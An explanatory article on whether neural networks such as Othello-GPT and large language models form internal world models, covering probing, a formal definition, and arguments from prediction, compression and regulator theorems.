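# Interventional evidence and compression arguments for world models in neural networks

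## What it means to say a network has a world model

In research on neural networks, a world model is an internal representation of the state of whatever produced the network's data. The state is the set of facts at one moment that determine what can happen next. In a board game, the state is the position of the pieces and whose turn it is. *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (Quanta Magazine) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives before acting. Researchers disagree about whether large language models, the networks behind chatbots, form anything similar, and about what would count as evidence that they do.

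Much of this argument has centred on Othello-GPT, a small network introduced in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network was trained on records of 20 million games, generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each record lists only the squares played, such as E3, D3, C4, and the network was given no description of the board or the rules. On games outside its training data, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

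Suppose two people look at that figure. One concludes that the network keeps track of the board, because the position determines which moves are legal. The other thinks correlations among the moves might be enough to explain the figure, such as which squares tend to follow which others and how late in a game the corners usually fill up. Such correlations are called surface statistics, meaning regularities that a network can use without representing the process behind them. The two people agree about every move the network has made but disagree about what happens between its input and its output.

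### Tokens, activations and probes

Othello-GPT has the same basic design as a large language model but is a tiny fraction of the size. Both work on tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). It is trained on next-token prediction, which means that it receives the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. This procedure doesn't reward good play or give the network any description of the board.

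The design in question is the transformer. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, of which Othello-GPT uses 512. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, eight of them in this case. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector as a "residual stream": every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. After the last layer the stream is therefore a plain sum,

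final vector = token's starting vector + contribution of layer 1 + … + contribution of layer 8,

and a last step converts this sum into probabilities for the next token. Each token has its own stream. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current one, and the rest of the layer works on each stream separately. After the moves E3, D3, C4, for example, the stream at C4 begins with information about C4 alone, and only attention can bring in the two earlier moves.

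A network's activations are all the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input. If Othello-GPT represents the position in a particular game, that representation must therefore be in the activations.

Researchers look for a world model with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one chosen fact from a network's activations. For Othello, a researcher runs the network on many games, stores the activations after each move, and computes the true board with an ordinary program. The researcher then trains the probe to predict from the activations whether a given square is empty, black or white, and tests it on positions not used in training. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three answers, using fixed weights, and picks the answer with the largest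 sum.

### A definition

Probing alone doesn't settle what we can conclude from a successful probe. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that researchers can test. Its example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a real living room. A camera produces images of the room, which form the input space X. The network turns these images into motor commands, which form the output space Y. If we divide the network at some middle layer and call the space of activations there Z, the first part, f₁, maps X to Z, and the second, f₂, maps Z to Y.

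The candidate world model, M, is the robot's position on a simplified floor plan. There are two ways to arrive at it. A person could look at the room and mark the robot's place on the plan, and this function from W to M has the name φ. Or one could let the camera and the first part of the network do their work, and then apply some simple function g to the activations. The network contains the world model if the two routes agree. With α for the camera's observation and w for a state of the world, the condition is

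g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w).

The same scheme fits Othello-GPT.

| Symbol | Robot vacuum cleaner | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| W, the world | the living room | a game in progress |
| α, the observation | the camera | writing down the moves |
| X, the input | images | the list of moves |
| Z, the internal space | activations partway through | the residual streams after some layer |
| Y, the output | motor commands | probabilities for the next move |
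| M, the model | position on a floor plan | contents of the 64 squares |
| g, the map from Z to M | a simple function | a probe |

Strictly, Z in a transformer has to include every token's stream at the chosen layer, since otherwise information could bypass Z. A probe that reads only the latest token's stream still qualifies, because g does not have to depend on the others.

Real networks almost never satisfy the equation exactly, so in practice the test is whether they satisfy it to a good approximation. Researchers have to judge how close is close enough, and some have accepted readings that were well above chance but far from perfect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that a network that satisfies the equation only approximately may be combining a world model with assorted rules of thumb. They also allow for "local" world models, which hold only for some inputs, and suspect that these are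 the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

The definition concerns a network's internals, so perfect performance is not enough to satisfy it. A program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a stored table. It would never make a mistake, but it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

### Why the map from activations to model must be simple

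If g could be any function, every network would satisfy the definition, because one could pick a g at random, call its output M, and claim that the network contained a world model.

Another, less obvious problem is that even a network with random, untrained weights preserves some information about its input. If it preserved the whole list of moves, a sufficiently complicated g could contain the rules of Othello, replay the game and produce a perfect board. Because g would be computing the board, its success would show only that the moves determine the board, which was already known, and that the network had not destroyed the information.

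For this reason, g must come from a class of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance. These are usually linear functions, but they can also be the value of a single neuron or a two-layer network with a limited number of neurons. The function φ must also be restricted, since an arbitrary scrambling of the facts about a living room is not a model of it. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use functions that a person can understand, and admit that this is vague.

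Whether a network counts as having a world model can depend on both the class of functions allowed as probes and the choice of world model M. Li, Hopkins and colleagues needed two-layer probes to read discs accurately as black or white, but later researchers found that linear probes were enough once they labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. A claim that a network has a world model is therefore incomplete without a specified model and class of probe.

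### "Learned" and "emergent"

A simple g can still succeed without showing that the network has learned anything, since the facts in M might be just as easy to read from the input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no function on X of the same simple kind as g gives the same result.

In Othello, a linear probe that found the occupied squares would give no evidence about what the network had learned. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied exactly when it is one of the four centre squares or appears in the list of moves, which is a linear function of the input. The colour of a disc is harder to recover, because a move can flip discs that have been on the board since the opening. Even so, a probe can get surprisingly far without accounting for flips. *How High is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes on Othello-GPT with a floor, the accuracy achievable from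 the placement of discs alone. A linear probe for black, white and empty squares was right 74.5% of the time, which is below the floor. With discs labelled by player, the linear probe was right 98.6% of the time, well above the floor.

Outside games, the input can contain more of the world's structure than it appears to. For example, counts of which words occur near each other contain a rough linear model of relations such as that between countries and their capitals. So if a language model's activations encode the locations of cities, researchers need further evidence to show that the network learned this in the required sense. The mathematician Floris Takens proved a stranger result about systems whose state consists of n numbers. If we record just one number from such a system at each step, then under mild conditions, 2n + 1 successive readings together contain a smoothly distorted copy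 of the full state. A network that predicted the next reading might therefore seem to have reconstructed the hidden system, even though its input already contained the reconstruction.

The simplicity of functions on X and Z can be awkward to compare if one space has far more dimensions than the other. In practice, one can instead replace the first part of the network with a random function and retrain the probe. If the probe then fails, the real network was probably doing something nontrivial to its input.

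The other condition looks at the output. A network that learns to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable will almost inevitably represent that distinction shortly before it gives its answer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function of the output yields it. They contrast the review labeller with a network that learned only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which researchers found a single neuron that tracked the writer's sentiment. One character of text does not reveal the sentiment, so the task did not make the result trivial. Othello-GPT looks safe on this count, since many different boards allow the same set of moves. A network that had learned to print the whole board after every move would fail, however accurate it was. (Elsewhere in machine learning "emergent" often describes an ability that appears suddenly during training.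 It has no such meaning here.)

A world model can pass both tests even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. In the same definition, "causal" refers to the separate condition that the output depends on M.

### States, transitions and simulators

Everything so far concerns the state at one moment, not whether the network also represents transitions, the rules by which one state turns into the next. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* explains the difference using computer scientist Jacob Andreas's spectrum of models. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. The 2025 definition describes a model of this kind. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where Mercury will be tomorrow. Working out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier takes a full simulator.

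Some researchers use the term "world model" only if a network represents how the world changes as well as its current state. *Beyond World Models* (2025) requires a representation of objects, their states and the rules that govern how those states change. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires an internal state that changes over time in a predictive way and reflects the consequences of actions. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) argue that decoding board states tells us little by itself about how Othello-GPT captures the structure of its data. They look for the rules instead, and find that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square. They leave open whether the network uses this information.

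Representing states and modeling transitions are different even in Othello. A network might correctly work out the board from the full list of moves after every turn without containing a general procedure that takes one board and one move and returns the next board. It is clearest to use "world model" only for the representation of states, and to mention transitions when a claim includes them.

The term has another meaning that is easy to confuse with both of these. World Labs, in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI. In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by acting, a world model is a network deliberately built as a simulator, which takes the current state and an action and predicts what comes next. The Indian Express, in *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, describes one that Google DeepMind released in October 2026,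 which generates interactive scenes and keeps them consistent for up to two minutes. In the notation above, Genie 4 is the entire network, from X to Y. Calling it a world model does not establish whether its activations contain a readable M.

### Kinds of evidence, and what people conclude from them

Kenneth Li, who led the Othello-GPT paper, uses a parable to distinguish three kinds of evidence in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* A crow outside a window can't see the board but hears two friends call out their Othello moves. After many games it begins to call out moves itself, and they are nearly always legal. This is behavioural evidence, which for a network means its outputs. Later one of the friends finds birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current position. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*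 (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this level of evidence representational, and in a network it comes from probes. Finally the other friend rearranges the seeds while the crow is distracted, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. The equivalent in a network is an edit, or intervention, in which a researcher changes the activations during a run so that they represent a different state, then checks whether the output changes to match. The textbook calls this kind of evidence mechanistic.

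Some researchers think that good enough behavioural evidence can show that a network has a world model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that a large network that learns to predict text accurately is learning a world model, because text is a projection of the world. He described what the network learns as "a compressed, abstract, usable representation". Prediction is linked to compression because accurate predictions make it possible to store the same data in fewer bits. On this view, a network that predicts varied data well enough must have captured what produced the data.

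Other researchers say a network has a world model only after someone has edited the supposed model and seen the output change to match. They want evidence that the network uses the representation, because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Van Duijn and colleagues consider interventions the strongest evidence available, but add that such evidence is scarce and comes mostly from small models and narrow tasks.

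On a third view, neither accurate prediction nor a successful edit is enough to show that a network has a world model. The network might rely on many heuristics, rules that each give the right answer in a limited set of cases. Together they could predict very well, and some could respond correctly to an edit, without forming one consistent model. Quanta Magazine reports this as the better description of today's language models. The third view concerns how much evidence the claim needs, so someone can hold it and still think that some networks, including language models, could meet the standard.

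## The argument from prediction and compression

Sutskever set out his argument in several talks and interviews in 2023. In March he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if you predict the next token well, "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He agreed that a language model learns statistics, but asked what about the world produces those statistics. People's thoughts, feelings and ideas shape what they write, so in his view a network that predicts their writing well enough must have learned something about those thoughts, feelings and ideas too.

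In the same month he discussed the idea with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him as saying that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". Alan Thompson's edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), gives his example of a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page the detective gathers everyone together and begins to announce the criminal's name. Grammar is enough to show that the next word is a name, and familiarity with the genre might favour some characters. To do better, a predictor needs to use the clues, such as who was in the house and who had a motive. Sutskever concluded that a network's understanding of the text increases as it predicts such words more accurately.

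Sutskever treats this as a matter of degree. Networks that train only on text never receive an image, yet their answers put red closer to orange than to blue. He attributes this to information about colour leaking slowly into text, where a network can pick it up if it has enough text. He also pointed to a neuron his colleagues at OpenAI had found that tracked sentiment in Amazon reviews. That finding supports him, but it came from looking inside the network, not from measuring how well it predicted.

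### Why a predictor is also a compressor

Sutskever moves freely between prediction and compression because anyone who has a good predictor can build a good compressor from it, and vice versa. Suppose that a sender and a receiver have identical copies of a predictor. If the predictor gives the next token a probability p, the sender can transmit that token at a cost of

−log₂ p bits.

A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit to encode, and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. A token that was certain takes no bits, because the receiver can already predict it. Confident mistakes take many bits. If the predictor gave the actual token a probability of one in a thousand, the sender needs about ten.

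Most of these costs are not whole numbers, so the sender can't simply write a separate code for each token. Arithmetic coding solves this by turning the whole sequence into one number between 0 and 1. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps only the part that belongs to the actual first token. The sender then divides this part among the possible second tokens, and so on. At the end, the width of the remaining interval is the product of all the probabilities. The sender transmits a binary number that lies inside it, and the receiver, who can make the same divisions, reads off the tokens one by one. Each halving of the interval requires one more binary digit, so the total comes to within two bits of

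L(D|M) = the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens in the data.

This is the code length of the data D given the model M. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that ordinary training reduces this same quantity, so training a language model is training a compressor. The paper also turns the file compressor gzip into a predictor by checking how many extra bits gzip needs for each possible continuation. Gzip was then used to complete images, with very noisy results.

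Othello-GPT was trained on games made up of random legal moves, so if eight moves are legal on the thirtieth turn of a game, each is equally likely.

| What the predictor takes into account | Moves with equal probability | Cost of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | log₂ 60 = 5.91 bits |
| Which squares are full | 31 | log₂ 31 = 4.95 bits |
| Which moves are legal | 8 | log₂ 8 = 3 bits |

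After 29 moves, 31 of the 60 squares are still empty. No predictor can average less than three bits here, because the choice among the eight legal moves is random. A predictor can reduce its average from 5.91 to 4.95 bits by ruling out the squares already played, which requires only the list of moves so far. The further reduction to three bits depends on the colours of the discs, since a legal move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs. A predictor that averages three bits must therefore have some way to separate the eight legal moves from the other 23 empty squares.

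Othello-GPT can't have done this by looking up the game in a memorised list. It trained on only 20 million games, and if players had eight choices at every turn, there would be more than 10²⁶ ways to play the first 29 moves. Almost every game is new to the network by this stage, so it must have some general procedure for telling legal moves from illegal ones. The compression argument is most convincing here, because we know both the lowest possible loss and the facts a predictor needs to reach it, but we can't use the argument to work out what the procedure is.

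### Counting the predictor itself

Three bits a move is the cost if the receiver already has the predictor. If not, the sender has to transmit that as well, and the full description length is

L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. A model compresses the data only if this total is less than the size of the raw data. The first term prevents cheating. A table containing every game in D would bring L(D|M) close to zero, but L(M) would be as large as the data.

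Rough figures for Othello-GPT show how the two terms compare. A transformer that size has about 25 million weights, which take up 400 million bits at two bytes each. Its 20 million training games contain about 1.2 billion moves. If the saving of nearly two bits at move 30 were typical, the network would save over two billion bits compared with a predictor that only keeps track of full squares, which is more than its weights take up. But a program that applied the rules of Othello would encode the moves in the same number of bits and take up a few kilobytes, so its L(M) would be thousands of times smaller.

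The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. *A theory of incremental compression* (Franz, Antonenko and Soletskyi, 2019) gives the example of a string of a million zeros, which a very short program can print. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to describe a predictor. It considers every program whose output matches the data so far and weights each one by 2 to the power of minus its length, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then makes its prediction by combining the programs' next outputs according to these weights. Franz and colleagues note that its predictions converge quickly on the true process behind the data. However, no algorithm can compute K(x) or Solomonoff's predictions, and no general method can even approximate K(x).

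The compression argument is very strong when applied to this ideal. The shortest program for 20 million random Othello games would almost certainly contain the rules, track the board, and store only the random choices, and so would contain a world model.

Sutskever thinks that training a neural network is a practical version of this search. In a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley in August 2023 (transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*), he described a network with many layers as a small computer whose weights are the program, so that training searches through programs. He also used compression to explain why training on ordinary text helps with tasks that the text never mentions. A good enough compressor, given two files X and Y together, will use patterns in X to shorten Y. The number of bits it saves compared with compressing them separately measures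 how much structure they share. If X is a large part of the internet and Y is some later task, learning to compress X should help with Y.

### What researchers have measured

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded speech. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The networks had to compress the data in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes, whereas the figures for gzip and LZMA2, another general-purpose compressor, are for whole files.

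| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights) | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla (70 billion weights) | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

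Chinchilla was trained on text, yet it compressed photographs better than the image format PNG, which reduced them to 58.5% of their original size, and speech better than the audio format FLAC, which reduced it to 30.3%. (The paper's abstract gives 43.4% for Chinchilla on images and 16.4% on speech, which don't match the full results.) Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which the network adapts to regularities in the data it has already received. This is a problem for a simple reading of Sutskever's argument, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a predictor can use this to save a lot of bits, much as PNG does, without representing the dog or the house in the photograph. Halving the size of an image is therefore weak evidence that a network models what the image shows.

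The last column differs greatly from the first because it includes the size of the model's weights. Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so counting them makes the compressed text 140 times larger than the original, and the small transformer has the best result. Delétang and colleagues found that, for each amount of data, the total got worse once the model exceeded a certain size. They estimate that the largest models would need to compress terabytes of data to save more space than their weights take up. Large language models do train on terabytes, so they might have the better totals on their own training data.

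The total code length for a dataset can also hide the inferences that matter most to Sutskever. Suppose the detective novel has six suspects and 500,000 characters, and that it compresses as well as Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia. The whole book then takes about 330,000 bits. A predictor with no idea who committed the crime needs log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, to encode the name, which is less than a thousandth of a percent of the total. Sutskever can reply that his claim is about very good prediction, where the network has exhausted the easy regularities and any further compression has to come from inferences like this one. But a network can achieve an impressive code length well before that point.

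Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They measured the average number of bits per character that 31 public models needed to encode web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. The texts were recent, so the models were less likely to have trained on them. The correlation between bits per character and the models' scores on 12 benchmarks was about −0.95 in each of three areas (knowledge, coding and mathematics) and −0.93 overall, so models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. A straight line predicted a model's overall score with a typical error of about three percentage points.

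The match was much weaker when the text had little to do with the benchmark, for example between knowledge scores and the compression of code. The calculation for mathematics also excluded three models because they had probably trained on the benchmark questions, and all three scored above the line. The result is good evidence that code length measures ability. It is much weaker evidence about world models, since code length and test scores both describe only a network's outputs. A larger network with more training data would probably improve on both, whatever form its internal representations took.

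*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) later found that the relationship between compression and programming ability was logarithmic rather than linear. The study used a large collection of unseen code from GitHub and compared models after a light round of extra training, intended to make the comparison fairer. With a logarithmic relationship, the same saving in bits goes with a different gain in ability depending on where a model starts.

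In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) measured code length for systems in which a model works with tools and other outside components. These components shortened the code in all five settings. In the chess setting, the component was a rule-based environment that limited the model to legal moves. The system needed fewer bits to specify a move, but the knowledge that saved those bits was in the environment, not in the network's activations. The total code length for the complete system doesn't show where the saving came from, but Qin and Zhang can measure a component's contribution by comparing the average code length with and without it.

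### Equal code lengths, different mechanisms

The same problem arises inside a single network. Suppose two networks agree on the probability of every move in every game of Othello. One represents the board and works out the legal moves from it. The other has thousands of rules, each covering a few patterns of moves, and has no representation of the board as a whole. At move 30 both give each legal move a probability of 1/8, so both need three bits to encode the move played.

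L(D|M) is the sum of −log₂ p over tokens, so for any given data it depends only on the probability the network gave to each token. Any two networks with the same outputs therefore have the same L(D|M), whatever happens between input and output. However low L(D|M) is, we can't use it to determine which of the two networks we have.

Only L(M) could distinguish them, and researchers seldom measure it. Huang and colleagues leave it out because it becomes negligible when spread over enough text. Delétang and colleagues count two bytes for every weight, which gives any two networks with the same number of weights the same L(M). Compressing the weights with ordinary software helps little. When Delétang and colleagues tried this on a transformer with 38 million weights, gzip reduced it only to 92.2% of its size and LZMA2 to 89.1%. A network might carry out a very simple computation and still have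 weights that gzip can barely compress.

Theorists often take L(M) to be the length of the shortest program that computes the network's output probabilities. By that definition, L(M) is the same for any two networks that give the same outputs for every possible input, even if they compute those outputs differently. To distinguish such networks, L(M) would have to be the length of a description of how each one reaches its outputs, and nobody has a standard way to write such a description for a large network.

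A defender of the compression argument can still say that the second network is unrealistic. Perhaps a set of rules that predicted every game perfectly would need far more weights than Othello-GPT has, or perhaps training would find the board first because it is simpler. Both suggestions are reasonable. However, they are claims about which networks can exist and which ones training tends to produce, and a low L(D|M) is not evidence for either. (Some theorems about optimal agents get further, but they assume good performance on a range of tasks.)

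### Charging for data as the network learns

Prequential (short for "predictive sequential") coding addresses part of this objection, because it gives the number of bits that learning requires without measuring L(M) directly.

The sender and the receiver both start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first Othello game using the untrained network, at a cost of about 5.91 bits a move. Both of them then train their networks on that game. The sender encodes the second game with the slightly improved network, both train again, and so on. By the end, the receiver has all the games and an identical copy of the trained network, although nobody has transmitted a single weight. If dᵢ is the i-th game and pᵢ stands for the network's predictions after training on the first i games, the cost is

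L_preq = the sum of −log₂ pᵢ(dᵢ₊₁),

plus the length of the training program, which is usually small. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, describe L_preq as the area under a learning curve.

Because the sender encodes each game before the network trains on it, a network gains nothing by memorising games. The method also distinguishes between networks that finish with identical outputs but learn at different speeds. If two networks both start at 5.91 bits a move and improve steadily to three, one that takes a million moves to get there needs about 1.5 million bits on top of the three bits a move, while one that takes 100 million moves needs about 146 million. Even the larger figure is well below the 400 million bits we got by counting Othello-GPT's weights. Delétang and colleagues likewise note that prequential coding compresses better for networks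 with very many weights, but they didn't use it because they would have had to train their models during both encoding and decoding.

Elmoznino and colleagues extend the reply by arguing that next-token training already rewards simple models, because its loss is itself a prequential code length. As a transformer processes a sequence, its activations after each item act as a temporary model of whatever produced the sequence, and it uses this model to predict the next item. To keep the total code length short, the network has to predict well after only a few items, and simple models usually allow this. One of their test tasks uses the game Mastermind, in which a hidden code of eight digits determines the response to each guess. A network that sees a series of guesses and responses can predict the next response well only by narrowing down the hidden code.

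Prequential coding still doesn't identify a mechanism. What Elmoznino and colleagues can prove is an upper bound,

K(D) ≤ L_preq + K(T),

where T is the learning algorithm and K(T) is its own complexity. A low total shows that the data has a short description. It doesn't show that the network works in the way that the shortest description would suggest. The formula also has the same blind spot as before, since it contains only output probabilities, although they now come from a series of networks. If two networks gave the same outputs at every stage of training, their prequential totals would be equal, even if one had learned to track the board and the other had accumulated thousands of rules. A high total is ambiguous too. A network might represent the board perfectly by the end and have taken a long time to learn it because of a badly chosen training method.

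The reply does rule out some alternatives. A network with a low prequential total can't be relying on a huge store of memorised games, but it could still be relying on a moderately large set of rules that are easy to learn.

### Whether language models favour short programs

If training reliably approximated Solomonoff's predictor, researchers would not need to measure L(M) in each case. That predictor gives far more weight to short programs, so a compact program that tracks the board would get more weight than a large collection of rules. Some theorists have claimed that ordinary language-model training approximates this predictor. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that it does not.

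Zenil and colleagues distinguish statistical regularities from those that a short program can reproduce. Claude Shannon's theory describes compressors that use the probability of each symbol in its context. A compressor that only counts how often digits follow each other needs over three bits for each digit of π, because their frequencies look random, but a short program can print as many of them as we like. Zenil and colleagues argue that the usual training loss rewards a network for matching the probabilities in its data but gives no extra weight to short programs.

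They also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights, on streams of digits from a known set of 177,591 programs. They compared each model with a simple code that only counts how often each digit has appeared. A mixture of predictors that gives this code a weight of 10% can never fall more than log₂ 10 (3.32) bits behind it, because the mixture always assigns at least a tenth of the probability that the code does. After 24 digits, every model had fallen further behind than this. The best was 4.5 bits behind, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. The models also gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs could produce.

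The result is somewhat less clear than the title suggests. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind it, and a mixture could do the same if it gave the simple code a much smaller weight. The models were also much smaller than the best current systems, and Zenil and colleagues exempt recent systems such as Fable and Astra, which they no longer consider purely statistical. A network could also have learned a compact model of something else during training, even if it doesn't treat strings of digits as Solomonoff's predictor would. Zenil and colleagues accept that networks may learn algorithms or structured representations, but they dispute that the training loss guarantees it.

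### Kepler and the stenographer

Even a very short description might capture the wrong thing. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, illustrate this with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who spent two decades recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler compressed these records into three laws of planetary motion. Given a few observations of Venus, he could use the laws to work out where it would be on later days. A stenographer who rewrote Brahe's catalogue in shorthand would also make it much shorter, but the shorthand would not help predict where Venus will be, because it uses regularities in how Brahe wrote things down rather than the regularities in planetary motion that Kepler used.

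Queloz and Beckmann are sympathetic to the compression argument. They define understanding as having a mental model of how the parts of a subject are related, and they think such a model always makes compression possible, since one doesn't need to store what one can predict. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. But different structures can allow the same amount of compression, so one can't infer from that amount what a system has understood. They think we should ask whether a language model has picked up the structure of the world that the text describes or only relations among the words.

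In Othello we can partly answer this from the code length. At move 30, a predictor can save the first bit or so from the notation alone, because no square appears twice in the record of a game. The other two bits depend on the colours of the discs. With ordinary text, nobody knows how to divide the savings this way, because nobody can list the facts about the world that determine the next word or calculate how many bits each one saves.

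Kepler's laws also worked for observations that Brahe never made, and Queloz and Beckmann count success on new, difficult and counterfactual cases among the signs of real understanding. In November 2025, Sutskever acknowledged to Patel that today's models generalize dramatically worse than people do.

Compression also doesn't guarantee a world model in the sense defined earlier, which requires that a simple function can read the state from the activations. Queloz and Beckmann discuss an extreme case of compression in logic. A single connective, ↑, which means "not both", can replace all the usual ones, such as "and", "or" and "not", and all of propositional logic then follows from one axiom. The system is tiny, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements are almost unreadable. They expect systems that learn only to predict to compress in a similarly unreadable way. People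 have to explain and teach what they understand, which pushes them towards a few clear principles, but next-token training puts no such pressure on a network. Othello-GPT could therefore have stored the colour of every disc in a compact form that no linear probe could read, with equally good predictions and the same code length.

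## Theorems that derive a model from good performance

Some researchers have tried to prove that a system can't perform well without a model of its environment. If such a proof applied to neural networks, good performance would be enough evidence that a network has a model. The theorems use different definitions of good performance, and their definitions of having a model differ even more.

### The good regulator theorem

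In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that responds to a system in order to control some outcome. For example, a heating controller responds to the weather in order to control the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby assumed that the regulator knows the exact state of the system. They called a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome Z as predictable as possible, by minimising the entropy

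H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z).

A room that is always at 20°C has an entropy of zero. So does a room that is always at 40°C.

According to the theorem as stated in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system. In practice, this means that its response is a function of the system's state. If a controller sometimes picks a high setting on cold days and sometimes a low one, and the two give different temperatures, then using at least one of them every time would give the temperature a lower entropy than mixing them, because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities. An optimal controller therefore never mixes them. If both settings give the same temperature, mixing does no harm, but it adds needless complexity, so the simplest optimal controller doesn't do it.

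The good regulator theorem proves much less than its title implies. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the function from the system's state to the regulator's action can also be trivial. For example, a controller that always uses the same setting is a constant function of the system's state.

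Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the theorem as a reference point for their own definition but think its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Othello-GPT, for instance, receives a list of moves rather than the board, and its training neither minimises the entropy of an outcome nor searches for the simplest network. Even if the premises held, we would learn little from the conclusion, because any perfect predictor of Othello moves, including one that relies on thousands of separate rules, has an output that is a function of the board.

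Virgo and colleagues prove a version that needs neither simplicity nor full knowledge of the environment. They call a regulator good if there is a set of acceptable pairs of internal and environment states that the combined system never leaves once inside. An observer can then treat the environment states paired with the current internal state as the ones the regulator believes possible. Because the system never leaves the set, these beliefs always change consistently with new input. So every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, even a doorstop, which has one internal state and therefore one unchanging belief. Virgo and colleagues accept this and say that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

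### Agents that cope with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt prove a more demanding result, about agents that still perform well after someone changes their environment. The environment is a set of variables linked by cause and effect. The agent observes some of them, makes one decision and receives a payoff. Its decision can't affect the other variables that determine the payoff, just as a forecast can't affect tomorrow's weather.

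In these theorems, an "intervention" is a change to the environment that produces the data, not an edit to a network's activations. It might force a variable to take some value, or do so with a certain probability.

Suppose the agent makes near-optimal decisions after every such change, when told what the change is. Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all environments, an outsider who knows how the payoff works can compute an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions. The model covers every variable that influences the payoff, including those the agent never observes.

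The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that an agent wins one point for correctly guessing whether a lawn is wet, and that we want to know p, the probability that the lawn is wet after someone turns on the sprinkler. We tell the agent that someone will turn on the sprinkler with probability q, and will otherwise dry the lawn. The lawn is then wet with probability qp, so a perfect agent switches from "dry" to "wet" when qp = 1/2. If it switches at q = 0.625, then

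p = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

We can repeat this with the sprinkler forced off. If the probability is different, the sprinkler affects the lawn. We couldn't learn this from a correlation between sprinklers and wet lawns alone.

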